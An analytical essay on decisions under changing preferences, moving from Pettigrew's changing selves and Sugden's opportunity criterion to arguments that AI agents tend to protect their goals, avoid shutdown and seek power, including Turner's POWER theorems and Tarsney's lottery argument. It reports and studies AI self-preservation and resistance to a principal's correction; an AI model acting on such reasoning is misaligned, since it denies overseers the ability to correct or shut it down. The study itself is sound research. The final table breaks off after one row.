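In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a summary of his book of the same name, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. On his account, the present self decides for the whole collective until the next self takes over. Since its decisions affect future selves, it must give their values some weight, though it may favour its own. It may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put it where it is. The person should then choose using a weighted average of all these selves' values.

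Suppose that his present self rates life without a child at 7 and life with one at 3. As a parent he would rate them at 2 and 10. If we ignore past selves and give his later self weight $w$, adopting is worth $3(1-w)+10w$, or $3+7w$. If he doesn't adopt, he never becomes that parent, and his later self presumably still rates childless life at 7. Not adopting is then worth 7, so he should adopt when $w$ is above 4/7. But if the parent's low rating of childless life counts anyway, not adopting is worth only $7(1-w)+2w$, or $7-5w$, and he should adopt when $w$ is above 1/3. At equal weights, the two methods give opposite answers. A theory of changing selves therefore has to decide which possible selves count, as well as how much. It seems odd to count the complaints of someone who will never exist, so the higher threshold is easier to defend.

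Pettigrew's project description at the University of Bristol compares averaging a person's values to pooling climate scientists' judgements about future sea levels. Averaging helps with the scientists' judgements because they are all estimating the same sea level, so their individual errors tend to cancel. The comparison gives less support to averaging values than it might seem to, because Dana in March and Dana in June are not both estimating how good Lisbon is. Pettigrew's moral argument is stronger, because it depends only on the idea that we shouldn't ignore someone whose life we are shaping.

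Isaacs rejects the averaging. He holds that decision theory tells an agent to maximise expected utility by its current beliefs and utilities, and that a person who foresees a later self with opposed aims should prevent that self from getting what it wants. A defender of this view can add that most people already care how satisfied they will be later, so giving the later self a separate weight would count its interests twice. This is a fair concern when setting $w$. If Dana's March score for Lisbon already includes her concern that she should enjoy the trip in June, the June preference needs less additional weight. But some people care nothing for a later self, or resent it. A man who loves his work might refuse to save for retirement because he despises the person he expects to become. On Isaacs's view, he would be right to refuse, yet he seems to have overlooked something.

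Pettigrew accepts that the duties between selves leave a lot of room in setting the weights. In his book he argues that selves with values closer to the present ones should get more weight, because otherwise people would act for a self they find alien. For example, a student who despises money might study business only because he expects to care about money later. But this rule makes $w$ smallest for large changes in values, which are often the ones where a committed plan becomes useless and flexibility would help most. An agent that follows the rule may accept a loss to stay flexible for small changes, yet restrict its future choices to guard against large ones.

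### Does rationality require an agent to protect its goals?

Much writing about advanced AI starts from the idea that an agent has reason to keep its present goal. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any efficient goal-directed system would acquire four sub-goals. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists these as becoming more efficient, protecting its goal from change, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Nick Bostrom later made a similar argument, which *Institutional AI* (2026) restates. An agent that keeps its present goals is more likely to act on them in the future, which helps to achieve them.

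*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) illustrates this with a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If something prompts it to consider preserving ecosystems instead, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and so keeps its current goal. This is the case $w=0$. If the system expects a 30% chance that someone will replace its goal, after which it would make no paperclips, it should be willing to give up to 30% of its output to prevent the change.

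*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out a stronger version of the argument, that a utility maximiser would never take an action it predicted would alter its utility function. This is too strong, because an agent's current goal can give it a reason to change that goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be readier to deal with it. The paperclip maker might similarly accept a new goal under threat from a more powerful AI, if refusing would mean fewer paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) also claims that an agent would change its own goal in some environments. In the contract and threat cases, the agent changes its goal to serve the one it already has, so $w$ is still zero.

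In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to find that rational choice is biased towards preserving desires, even when those desires are picked at random. A bias allows exceptions, but it is still a concern for the agent's principal. If Dana's assistant has drifted into choosing airlines by legroom, she needs to correct it, and an assistant that gave weight only to its current goal would have a reason to avoid the correction.

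Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires goal preservation. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The usual argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will stop wanting to overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all through the first day and doesn't press it. On the second day she stops painting, but she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't neglecting any goal she has. Southan and colleagues conclude that an agent does not, just by abandoning its goal, fail to take a required means to a goal it holds.

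An obvious reply is that Marian goes wrong on the first evening, when she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she presses the button, but doesn't press it. Southan and colleagues answer that the wall can fail to turn blue only after she has stopped caring, so she never fails at a goal while she holds it. But someone can be irrational about means without failing at the goal. Someone who wants to catch a noon train and deliberately leaves her ticket at home has made her mistake before noon, even if by noon she no longer wants to travel.

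The reply succeeds if Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue, whatever she later wants. If her goal is to paint it for as long as she feels like painting, the goal is conditional on its own persistence in Parfit's sense, and she loses nothing by letting it lapse. Means-rationality alone doesn't determine which kind of goal an agent has. The timing argument therefore shows that we can't derive goal preservation for every rational agent, but it offers little reassurance about a system whose goal concerns how the world turns out.

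The same difference appears in how a designer writes the agent's objective. Let $V_t$ be the objective that the agent holds at time $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the world then. The designer can have it maximise either

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t)\quad\text{or}\quad\sum_t V_t(s_t).$$

An agent that uses the sum on the left judges every later state by its initial objective, so it has a reason to protect that objective. If it uses the sum on the right, it judges each state by the objective it holds at the time. This removes its reason to protect the initial objective but gives it a reason to adopt one that is very easy to satisfy. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2016 for agents that evaluate the future by their future utility function. Giving later objectives full weight is therefore safe only if the agent can't choose them.

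The forum essay *Don't go bankrupt, don't go rogue* applies similar reasoning to people who gain power and lose sight of why they wanted it. Its toy model multiplies the power someone would have by the share of it that would still serve her current goals, with a negative share if the power would work against them. Her present position scores 1. With four times her present power and a share of −25%, she would score −1, so she would do better to become weaker and make an eighth of her present progress. Doubling her power is worthwhile only if more than half of it still serves her current goals. The model sets $w$ to zero, although the essay allows that new goals may be better than old ones. The essay also suggests another test, whether the earlier self would endorse the bargain.

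### Endorsing the process of change

Many of these cases become easier if we ask whether the agent now endorses the process that would change its objective. The potential addict doesn't want a drug to determine her preferences. The young Russian regards the comforts of wealth as a corrupting influence. But someone who decides to adopt may be happy for raising a child to change her, even though she can't say exactly what she will want afterwards. Dana might likewise defer to whatever she comes to prefer after travelling more, but object if she came to prefer beaches because an app kept showing them to her.

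A person's approval after a nudge is a poor substitute for her approval beforehand. Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* discusses a concern that Paul and Sunstein raised in 2019 about judging a nudge by whether the person approves of it. If the nudge leads to an experience that changes her values, she may approve only because it changed them, and a more manipulative nudge might produce even stronger approval. Asking her beforehand avoids this problem, provided the same influence hasn't already affected her values.

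Present endorsement can still be mistaken. A dogmatic person may endorse no process that could change his mind, and a recruit may be eager for a cult to remake him. Endorsement can also change, so we still have to decide which self has authority. But it lets someone accept a change without knowing its result, which she can't do if she judges every later objective by her present one. When an agent acts for a principal, the principal's endorsement should be decisive. An assistant whose objective has drifted might not endorse its own correction, but its job is to serve Dana's objective.

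The test also affects how much to pay for flexibility. Suppose an agent gives full weight to objectives that it would reach by a process it endorses, and none to the others. Let $q_e$ be the chance of an endorsed change and $q_r$ the chance of one that it rejects. Flexibility is then worth its cost when

$$q_e-q_r>\frac{c}{G}.$$

In the original example, the right-hand side is 0.2. Suppose the total chance of change is 50%, with a 40% chance of an endorsed change and a 10% chance of a rejected one. The difference is 0.3, which is more than 0.2, so the agent should stay flexible. If the two chances are swapped, the agent should bind itself, even though the total chance of change is still 50%.

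The agent may do better than either by making the commitment depend on the cause of the change. The Russian could have told his wife to refuse if he had just grown used to being rich, and to consent if he had learned that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year. She would then have to judge which had happened, and in middle age he would have a strong incentive to blame the moneylenders whether or not they were the reason.

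## Is more opportunity better for people whose preferences are unstable?

People can give a later objective the right weight only if they forecast it, or at least judge the process that will produce it. The economist Robert Sugden thinks they often don't need to do either. A 30-year-old choosing a pension plan doesn't know whether at 75 she will want to take a cruise, pay for care or leave money to a home for stray dogs, but she can tell that a larger pension is better for her than a smaller one. Sugden uses this example in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* (2021) to defend the approach of his 2018 book, which judges economic arrangements by what they let people choose.

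Welfare economists usually judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's preferences, and assume that those preferences are consistent. Sugden thinks psychological evidence shows that they often aren't. When choices conflict, many behavioural economists try to work out what the person would have chosen without errors, but Sugden doubts that there is always an answer. He discusses an experiment in which people valued the same investment under two descriptions. For example, one might say that €100 would become €201 in twelve years, and the other that it would earn 6% a year. If someone misunderstood compound interest, the experimenters treated the value she gave when told the payout as correct. Sugden replies that neither description is more correct than the other. That seems too strong in this case, because someone who can't work out the payout from the rate doesn't know what she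 is buying. His doubt is more convincing about tastes. If Dana prefers Lisbon after talking to a friend and the hills after seeing a photograph, there may be no error to remove.

Sugden's alternative, in *The opportunity criterion* (2004), starts from the intuition that opportunity and responsibility both have moral value. His "responsible agent" treats whatever she will want later as her own preference, even if she can't predict it and wouldn't like it now. She leaves the later decision to her later self, owes nobody an explanation for it and doesn't complain about the result. In terms of the earlier calculations, she sets $w$ to 1 for whichever preference she has when she chooses, whether or not she endorses how she acquired it.

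### What the criterion asks of an economy

For a single person, adding an option to a menu improves it if the option isn't plainly worse than one already there. This doesn't extend directly to a whole economy, because one person's choice can rule out another's. A hundred people may each be able to afford the only flat with a sea view, but only one of them can have it. Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, therefore looks at combinations of choices that people could all make at once.

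In his model, people start with some goods and some money, and a trading institution offers each of them a menu of trades. A combination of trades is feasible if whatever some people gain, others give up. A trade is dominated if the person's menu offers another that leaves her with the same goods and more money. An economy meets the opportunity criterion if

- the trades that people actually choose are feasible together, and
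- every feasible combination that the menus leave out includes a dominated trade for at least one person.

So if a combination is missing, at least one person had no reason to agree to it. A ban on trade fails this test. If Ana has wine, Ben has money, and neither has a better offer than exchanging a bottle for €10, the ban prevents a trade that both have reason to make. A stronger version applies the test to every group within the economy, using only what the group's members own.

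Sugden proves that an economy meets even the stronger version if everyone can trade at the same prices and the market clears, meaning that the chosen trades are feasible together. Let $q_{i,g}$ be the amount of good $g$ that person $i$ gains (negative if she gives it up), and let $p_g$ be its price, with the price of money set at 1. At market prices her trade is worth

$$v_i=\sum_g p_g\,q_{i,g}.$$

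Now take any group, and any feasible combination of trades among its members that their menus leave out.

1. Whatever one member gains, others give up, so the values $v_i$ add up to zero.
2. If someone's $v_i$ is negative, she is getting less than the market would give her. She could end up with the same goods and more money by trading at market prices, so her trade is dominated.
3. If every $v_i$ is exactly zero, all the trades are at market prices, and each is either on that person's menu or dominated. At least one isn't on the menu, because the menus leave this combination out, so that trade is dominated.

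Suppose wine costs €10 a bottle and Ben wants to buy two bottles from Ana for €16. At market prices, this trade would gain Ben €4 and lose Ana €4. Ana can sell the bottles for €20, so she loses nothing if her menu leaves out Ben's offer.

The proof's only assumption about Ana's and Ben's preferences is that each would rather have more money than less. The result would still hold if Ana wanted a bottle more when it stood next to a more expensive one. Sugden does need people's behaviour to be predictable enough for someone to set prices that clear the market. He shows that such prices exist if total demand responds smoothly to prices and if, at extreme prices, people on balance want more money. He offers these conditions as plausible generalisations about behaviour rather than deriving them from rational choice.

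A very small economy can meet the stronger criterion even if people face different prices. Suppose Ana can buy wine at €8 or sell it at €12, while Ben can buy only at €12 and sell only at €8. With just these two people, the arrangement meets the criterion. If we add a second Ana and a second Ben, it fails, because it doesn't let the two Bens trade with each other at €10, which would be better for both than the prices they are offered. Sugden proves that an arrangement keeps meeting the criterion, however many copies of the economy we add, only if each good has almost exactly one price.

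In an economy that meets Sugden's criterion, people can get whatever they want and are willing to pay for. This is little help to someone with nothing to sell, and Sugden accepts that his criterion doesn't address distribution.

### Why does Sugden think money pumps are benign?

Economists often warn that other people can exploit inconsistent preferences. Suppose Dana prefers Friday's flight to Thursday's, Saturday's to Friday's, and Thursday's to Saturday's, and will pay €5 for each swap. If she starts with Thursday's ticket, after three swaps she has it back and is €15 poorer. A trader could repeat this series of trades, called a money pump, until she runs out of money.

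In Sugden's 2004 model, rational traders compete to profit from consumers whose preferences may be incoherent, and the resulting equilibrium meets the opportunity criterion. He concludes that money pumps are benign overall when traders compete. If one trader charges Dana €5 for a swap, a rival can offer the same swap for €4 and still profit, and another can offer it for €3. This continues until she pays only the difference between the tickets' market prices. If all three tickets cost €180, she can go round the cycle as often as she likes and lose nothing. Traders looking for such profits also buy tickets where they are cheap and sell them where they are expensive, which brings prices together for everyone else.

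The argument depends on competition. If only one booking app knows about Dana's cycle, or if she can't easily leave it, the app can keep charging her €5. Real swaps also take some work, so she would pay a little each time even in a competitive market. According to *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, someone whose tastes change is in general open to a money pump, but nobody can manipulate her into impoverishing herself in a market if her preferences meet a condition called effective consistency. Sugden doesn't require this condition, but his conclusion is weaker. Dana can get what she wants at each moment at a competitive price, but she may still end up with a trip she regrets.

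### Does a longer menu give more freedom?

Sugden's criterion doesn't measure how much opportunity any one person has. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank menus by the freedom they give the chooser. They proposed three axioms, in which $\sim$ means equal freedom, $\succ$ means more freedom and $\succeq$ means at least as much:

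- Any two menus with a single item give equal freedom, so $\{x\}\sim\{y\}$.
- Two different items give more freedom than one of them alone, so $\{x,y\}\succ\{x\}$.
- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change their order. If $x$ is in neither $A$ nor $B$, then $A\succeq B$ exactly when $A\cup\{x\}\succeq B\cup\{x\}$.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that anyone who accepts all three axioms must rank menus by the number of items on them, even though each axiom looks harmless. Thursday alone and Friday alone give equal freedom, so by the third axiom the two menus still give equal freedom when we add Saturday to both. Repeating this step shows that all menus of two items give equal freedom, then all menus of three, and so on. Thursday and Friday together give more freedom than Thursday alone, so adding Saturday to both shows that three items give more freedom than two.

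Counting options treats near-duplicates as new freedom. Suppose one travel agent offers Dana seats 14A, 14B and 14C on the same flight to Lisbon, and another offers her seat 14A or a week's walking in the hills. By the count, the first agent gives her more freedom. The problem comes from the third axiom, which requires that if seat 14A alone and the walking holiday alone give equal freedom, they remain equal when we add seat 14B to each. But the extra seat hardly matters to someone who already has 14A, while it lets someone who could only go walking choose Lisbon.

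In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed a ranking that takes similarity into account, and Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, identified three axioms that only this ranking satisfies. If we count groups of similar items, Dana's three seats count as one. Someone still has to decide what is similar. A nine o'clock flight is much like a ten o'clock one, and a ten o'clock flight like an eleven o'clock one, but continuing this way would group the morning flights with the evening ones. Similarity also depends on what Dana cares about. If she panics in window seats, 14A and 14C are very different to her.

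Amartya Sen objected that the value of a menu depends on what is in it. It would be odd to say that someone with three dreadful options has as much freedom as someone with three excellent ones. He suggested using people's preferences to supplement a ranking by freedom, but *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* shows that the combined ranking is fully consistent only if preferences already agree with the freedom ranking wherever that ranking applies.

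If we judge menus by both their length and their best item, one menu can tie with two others that don't tie with each other. Suppose Dana prefers a particular flat to any hostel, and we call two menus equal when one is longer and the other has the better best item. A menu with only the flat then ties with a menu of two hostels. It also ties with a menu that adds a third hostel no better than the first two. But the three-hostel menu beats the two-hostel menu, because it is longer and its best item is just as good.

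Sen's suggestion is also harder to apply when preferences change, because we have to decide which preferences to use. If Dana hates hostels in March and enjoys them in June, the same menu is poor in one month and good in the other. Kreps's sum over possible tastes avoids choosing a single taste, but we have to list the tastes and specify how much is at stake under each.

Sugden himself doubts that anyone can measure opportunity, and the title of his 2003 article includes "the impossibility of measuring it". In *Opportunity as mutual advantage*, Sugden (2010) argues that measures based on a menu's contents miss the open-ended side of opportunity. For example, Dana might ask for a boat trip that no company has listed, and someone may offer it if she will pay enough. Sugden would judge fairness by comparing real incomes, which he thinks are meaningful if markets already provide this kind of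 opportunity. That fits the pension example, where nobody has to list what the money might buy. But real income leaves out options that money can't buy, such as living near one's family.

### Reforms that give some options and remove others

Even without a general measure, we can say that a menu has improved if it keeps all its old options and gains a new one. Few economic reforms do that for everyone. Suppose wine costs €5 a bottle in one country and €15 in another, and neither allows trade across the border. After they open the border, wine costs €10 in both. Carla lives in the first country and has €60. The reform cuts the number of bottles she can buy from twelve to six, but lets the winegrowers around her sell at twice the old price.

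Sugden (2021) answers this by comparing what groups of people can do. For each group, he takes the set of feasible combinations of trades that its members' menus either allow or make pointless because somebody has a better offer. Opportunity in his sense increases if these sets grow. Opening the border passes this test, because groups that span it can now trade, and no group loses a combination that its members could have arranged among themselves. Carla may find this unsatisfying, because she can still offer a grower €5 for a bottle but no grower has any reason to accept.

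Crettez (2022), in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*, adds a condition that protects Carla better. A reform must meet the stronger opportunity criterion and also let people stick to their initial choices. The government can arrange this by paying each person the extra cost of her old trades at the new prices. If Carla used to buy six bottles and keep €30, she receives €5 per bottle, €30 in total. She then has €90, so she can again buy six bottles and keep €30. A grower who used to sell six bottles pays €30 and can also repeat her old trade. Domestic purchases and sales balanced before the border opened, so the payments add up to zero.

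Carla still can't buy twelve bottles, because €90 pays for only nine. In Crettez's view, people should take responsibility for what they didn't choose before the reform, so Carla has no grounds to complain about losing an option she had passed up. This is hard on people with unstable preferences. If Carla develops a taste for wine next year, she will want an option she has lost, and the compensation protects only the choice she made last year.

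### People who want to limit themselves

Sugden's responsible agent never wants to restrict her future choices, but many people do. Christian Schubert argues in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) that this agent is therefore not a convincing role model, and that people would not all agree to a standard based on her. People who are unsure what they will want may look for constraints that keep their lives coherent, make choosing easier or protect them from passing emotions. Schubert would judge institutions more by whether they let people try out and learn new preferences than by whether they let people satisfy the ones they already have.

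In a reply with the same main title, Sugden (2015) says that a responsible agent is free to cultivate better preferences before she acts on them. He also doubts that learning is most people's main concern. Few people would do their weekly shopping at a small shop that sells only exotic products they have never tried if they could go to a supermarket that stocks everything they usually buy. This is a good argument against replacing ordinary opportunity with opportunity to learn, but it doesn't show that learning should count for nothing.

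Self-imposed limits are a bigger problem for Sugden, because a market tends to undo them. Whenever someone wants to escape a constraint, somebody else can make money by helping. Dana's fixed ticket to her sister's wedding commits her only because she can't resell it. If another traveller offers her €180 for the ticket, the trade is feasible and neither has a clear reason to refuse it. An economy that meets the opportunity criterion has to allow the trade, so the ticket no longer commits her to going.

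Sugden accepts that some people want enforceable limits, for example on addictive products, and that his criterion may need amending for them. He thinks such cases are exceptional, although in 2021 he conceded that he may have been too casual in doubting that people often recognise their own self-control problems. These problems are probably rarer in grocery shopping than in gambling or saving for retirement, so the criterion seems safer to apply to grocery shopping.

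### Do people also need the ability to choose?

Sugden describes autonomy as a person's sense of being in control of her actions. *Taking psychology seriously* objects to his approach on the grounds that opportunity alone doesn't give her that sense, because she also needs the capabilities to act as an agent. Given the same four hundred flights to choose from, one person may compare them calmly while another gives up and picks at random. The paper bases its criticism on self-determination theory, a psychological account by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan that emphasises people's need to feel competent and autonomous.

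Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo had made a related criticism, and Sugden answered them by comparing agency to health. Both contribute to well-being, but people can pursue either by choosing among their options, for example by taking an evening course or a more interesting job. His answer is less convincing when someone lacks the ability to choose, since she would need that ability to pick the right course.

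Sugden allows two exceptions, and illustrates them with Dold and Rizzo's example of a small German town where a hypermarket opens. Some residents may wish to stay away because they fear what it will do to their tastes, yet find its low prices irresistible. Neighbours who never shop there may also pick up its customers' new tastes, and this may weaken the neighbours' sense of agency. Sugden admits that his book didn't consider the second possibility. Looking at what each resident can buy wouldn't reveal this second problem, because the neighbours may have as many options as before.

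### Can there be too many options?

Long menus might also put people off choosing at all. In a study from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop that displayed either 6 or 24 jams. The large display attracted 60% of the shoppers who passed, and the small one 40%. But about 30% of those who stopped at the small display later bought a jar, compared with 3% of those who stopped at the large one. Overall, roughly 12% of the shoppers who passed the small display bought jam, compared with 2% of those who passed the large one.

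Later research doesn't support such a large effect in general. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. On average, larger menus made outcomes worse by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. The results varied a lot between experiments, however, so larger menus may have done harm in some settings and good in others. Sugden cites this analysis against Schubert and adds that Amazon and Walmart have succeeded with enormous ranges of products. But Amazon lets customers search and filter, so they rarely face the whole range.

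In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analyzed 99 results from 7,202 participants to find when larger menus hurt. They found more overload when the options were hard to compare, when the task was difficult (for example, because time was short), when people were unsure of their preferences, and when people wanted to spend little effort on the decision. After accounting for these conditions, they found a significant overload effect overall. An average effect near zero is therefore a poor predictor of how a particular menu will affect people.

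The finding about unsure preferences matters most for Dana. The less she knows about what she will want, the more she gains from having many dates available, but the harder she may find it to choose among them. Her assistant could keep many dates open and show her only three or four at a time. This would give the assistant a good deal of influence over which one she picks.

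## Will an agent that keeps its own options open seek power?

An assistant needs some control over Dana's account and card to hold many bookings open for her. If it wanted those options for itself, it would need the same control, and Dana would have less control as a result. Omohundro's argument that AI systems would acquire resources raises the same worry on a larger scale. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that a system pursuing even a harmless goal could cause serious harm through side effects. They found Omohundro's case intuitively compelling but mostly philosophical, and built a mathematical model of it.

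### Measuring an agent's power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For an agent in state $s$ of a Markov decision process, their measure is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total reward the agent can expect from $s$ if its reward function is $R$. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience, and a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full value. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next, and the fraction in front converts the total to an average per step. POWER has the same form as the value of a menu to the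 diner who didn't know whether she would want salad or steak, with reward functions in place of tastes.

Suppose a robot can go left to a single room and stay there, or right to a hall with three rooms and settle in one of them. The reward in each room is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of $n$ such numbers is $n/(n+1)$ on average, so the room on the left has a POWER of 0.5 and the hall has a POWER of 0.75. If we ignore what the robot collects on the way, it should go right whenever the best of the four rooms is on the right. Each room is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal for three quarters of the possible reward functions.

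The robot can behave this way without caring about power. It knows which room it wants, and that room is usually on the right. Only someone who doesn't know its reward function needs probabilities to predict where it will go.

### What the theorems prove

The three-quarters figure doesn't depend on the rewards being uniform random numbers. If the rooms are worth 9, 4, 2 and 1 in some order, there are 24 orders, and the 9 is on the right in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues generalise this by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes it best to go left, swapping the reward on the left with one on the right makes it best to go right. Two different reward functions never become the same one after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favour right as favour left. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" reward functions.

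The argument requires a symmetry in the environment, with the right side containing a copy of the left. This means we can relabel the states so that everything the robot could do after going left matches something it could do after going right. For the result to hold however patient the robot is, the copy has to match step by step, which is a demanding condition. A strict advantage for going right also requires some patience, because with $\gamma=0$ the robot compares only the two places it could enter next and is equally likely to prefer either.

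The condition is much easier to meet for an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, because the rewards it collects before settling into a final state or cycle of states don't affect that average. We then need to compare only the states or cycles in which the agent could end up. If one set of these contains a copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining possibilities, most reward functions favour the larger set at least as often as the smaller one.

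Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one final screen permanently, but a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other end points. Escaping is therefore best for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score. If shutting down an AI agent similarly leaves it in one permanent state, most reward functions give it a reason to avoid shutdown.

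An agent doesn't always do best by going where its POWER is highest. In one of their examples, a state that can reach three outcomes has a POWER of 3/4, and a state that can reach only two of them has a POWER of 2/3. Going to the less powerful state is still best for two thirds of reward functions. For those functions, both states can reach the best outcome, and going through the more powerful state is a detour.

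The theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues state that the theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Counting arrangements of rewards gives each one equal weight, although designers try to choose good ones.

### Do modest aims remove the tendency?

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that an agent that wants only a good enough result need not have less reason to seek options than one that wants the best result. They call a decision rule retargetable if we can redirect its choices by changing a setting, such as the reward function. Suppose that whenever the rule picks left, $n$ different swaps of the rewards would each make it pick right, and no two of the resulting arrangements coincide. Then at least $n/(n+1)$ of all arrangements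 favour right or leave the two sides tied. The robot's hall allows three swaps, so the bound is again three quarters.

The result also applies to agents that usually but not always choose the better option, and to agents that pick the best of a few random candidates. It applies to agents that seek the worst outcome too, since the worst of the four rooms is also usually on the right. It doesn't apply to a rule that always goes left, because no swap of rewards would change its direction.

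Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that meet its standard. Suppose a Pac-Man player values death, a cherry and an apple at 10, 5 and 0, in some order, and accepts anything worth at least 3. In two of the six orders, only the fruits are acceptable, so the player survives. In the other four, death and one fruit are acceptable, so the player survives half the time. Averaged over the six orders, it survives two thirds of the time, as a maximiser would. Lowering the standard to 0 leaves the survival rate at two thirds, because it makes the fruits acceptable in every order as well as death.

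Simon's satisficer instead takes the first acceptable option it finds. If the robot looks at the room on the left first and accepts anything worth more than 0.2, it stays there for 80% of reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli's result doesn't apply to this rule, because the rule depends on the order of search as well as on the rewards. A low standard can therefore remove the tendency if the agent considers the unambitious option first. With a standard of 0.9, however, the robot rejects the left-hand room for 90% of reward functions.

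An agent must also be able to use its options. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which players explore a temple full of traps. The algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing its rewards can't send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a better algorithm, can learn to reach much more of the temple. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so will more often produce agents that seek power. That seems plausible, since people want general-purpose systems so they can direct them to many tasks, but the evidence comes from two algorithms in one game.

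In the same game, the result depends on whether we count moves or outcomes as options. The player starts with five possible moves, one of which is down. If an agent cares only about the immediate reward for each move, at least four fifths of reward arrangements favour a move other than down. But if every other move leads to death and the agent cares where it ends up, most reward functions favour going down. Pattanaik and Xu's ranking of menus had a similar problem, since Dana's three seats on one flight could count as three options or as one.

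### How strong is the case against these arguments?

Gallow agrees that an agent with randomly chosen desires will be biased towards acts that give it more choices later, but he finds no such bias towards survival or gathering resources. He also points out that something can be worth having but not worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to seek it because he values the time it would take more than the money. Having more options also has drawbacks, since they take longer to consider and may provoke resentment in others.

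Going right is the better choice for the robot under 75% of reward functions if there is no penalty for it, 65% if the penalty is 0.1, and only about half if the penalty is 0.25.

Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either. But people worry about AI systems gathering resources because resources would put the systems in a better position for later choices, which a one-off choice leaves out. Gallow also considers sequences of choices, and there he finds a bias towards having more choices. He denies that this is a bias towards power in the ordinary sense.

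Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues for a closer link. He compares positions by the lotteries they offer, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent in each position could bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney applies this to survival. Survival offers every lottery that destruction does, and usually more, because an agent that survives could do nothing and let the world go roughly as it would have without the agent.

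Gallow and Tarsney seem to disagree about what counts as the same outcome. In the choices Gallow thinks matter for a real AI, different acts always lead to outcomes that differ in some way the agent might care about. For example, an agent might prefer being destroyed to sitting idle, so surviving would not give it every outcome that destruction would. Tarsney's simplification is reasonable for goals about the wider world, such as the number of paperclips in it. It is less reasonable if we know nothing about what the agent wants.

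Tarsney also finds a limit to his own argument, because we can't always say which of two positions gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise the chance of any one to a half and leaves the others with a sixth each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 expects a value of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 expects 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. To predict which an agent will choose, we need to know whether many outcomes would satisfy it or only a few.

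This matters less if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would find such power attractive, unless it already expects to do well or would lose too much by trying. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things the agent wants, Tarsney thinks the argument may be of little use for predicting what agents will do. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is reason enough to worry.

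How far this applies to real systems depends on how they get their goals. Tarsney doesn't claim that future AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he leaves open whether giving them good ones will be hard. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose 2024 criticism Tarsney discusses, argues that the theorems about reward functions don't strongly support fears of catastrophe. Turner has argued that training with a reward function doesn't necessarily produce a system that pursues that reward. Counting reward functions may therefore be a poor way to predict a trained system's goals.

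### What if the agent doesn't know its own later goal?

In all these arguments, an observer is uncertain about what the agent wants, as when we don't know which room the robot wants but the robot does. An agent that expects its objective to drift is uncertain about what it will want later. The theorems don't cover such an agent, and Tarsney explicitly assumes agents that are certain their utilities won't change. The same arithmetic still suggests what such an agent would do, but this is an inference, not an established result.

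Suppose that the robot must choose a direction today but will find out only in the hall how much it values each room. It gives its later objective full weight and has no preference today. By going left it expects 0.5, and by going right it expects 0.75, so every robot of this kind goes right, and will pay up to 0.25 to do so. Robots that already know their objective differ from one another:

| Cost of going right | Robots that know their objective and go right | Robots that will learn it later and go right |
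|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 100% |
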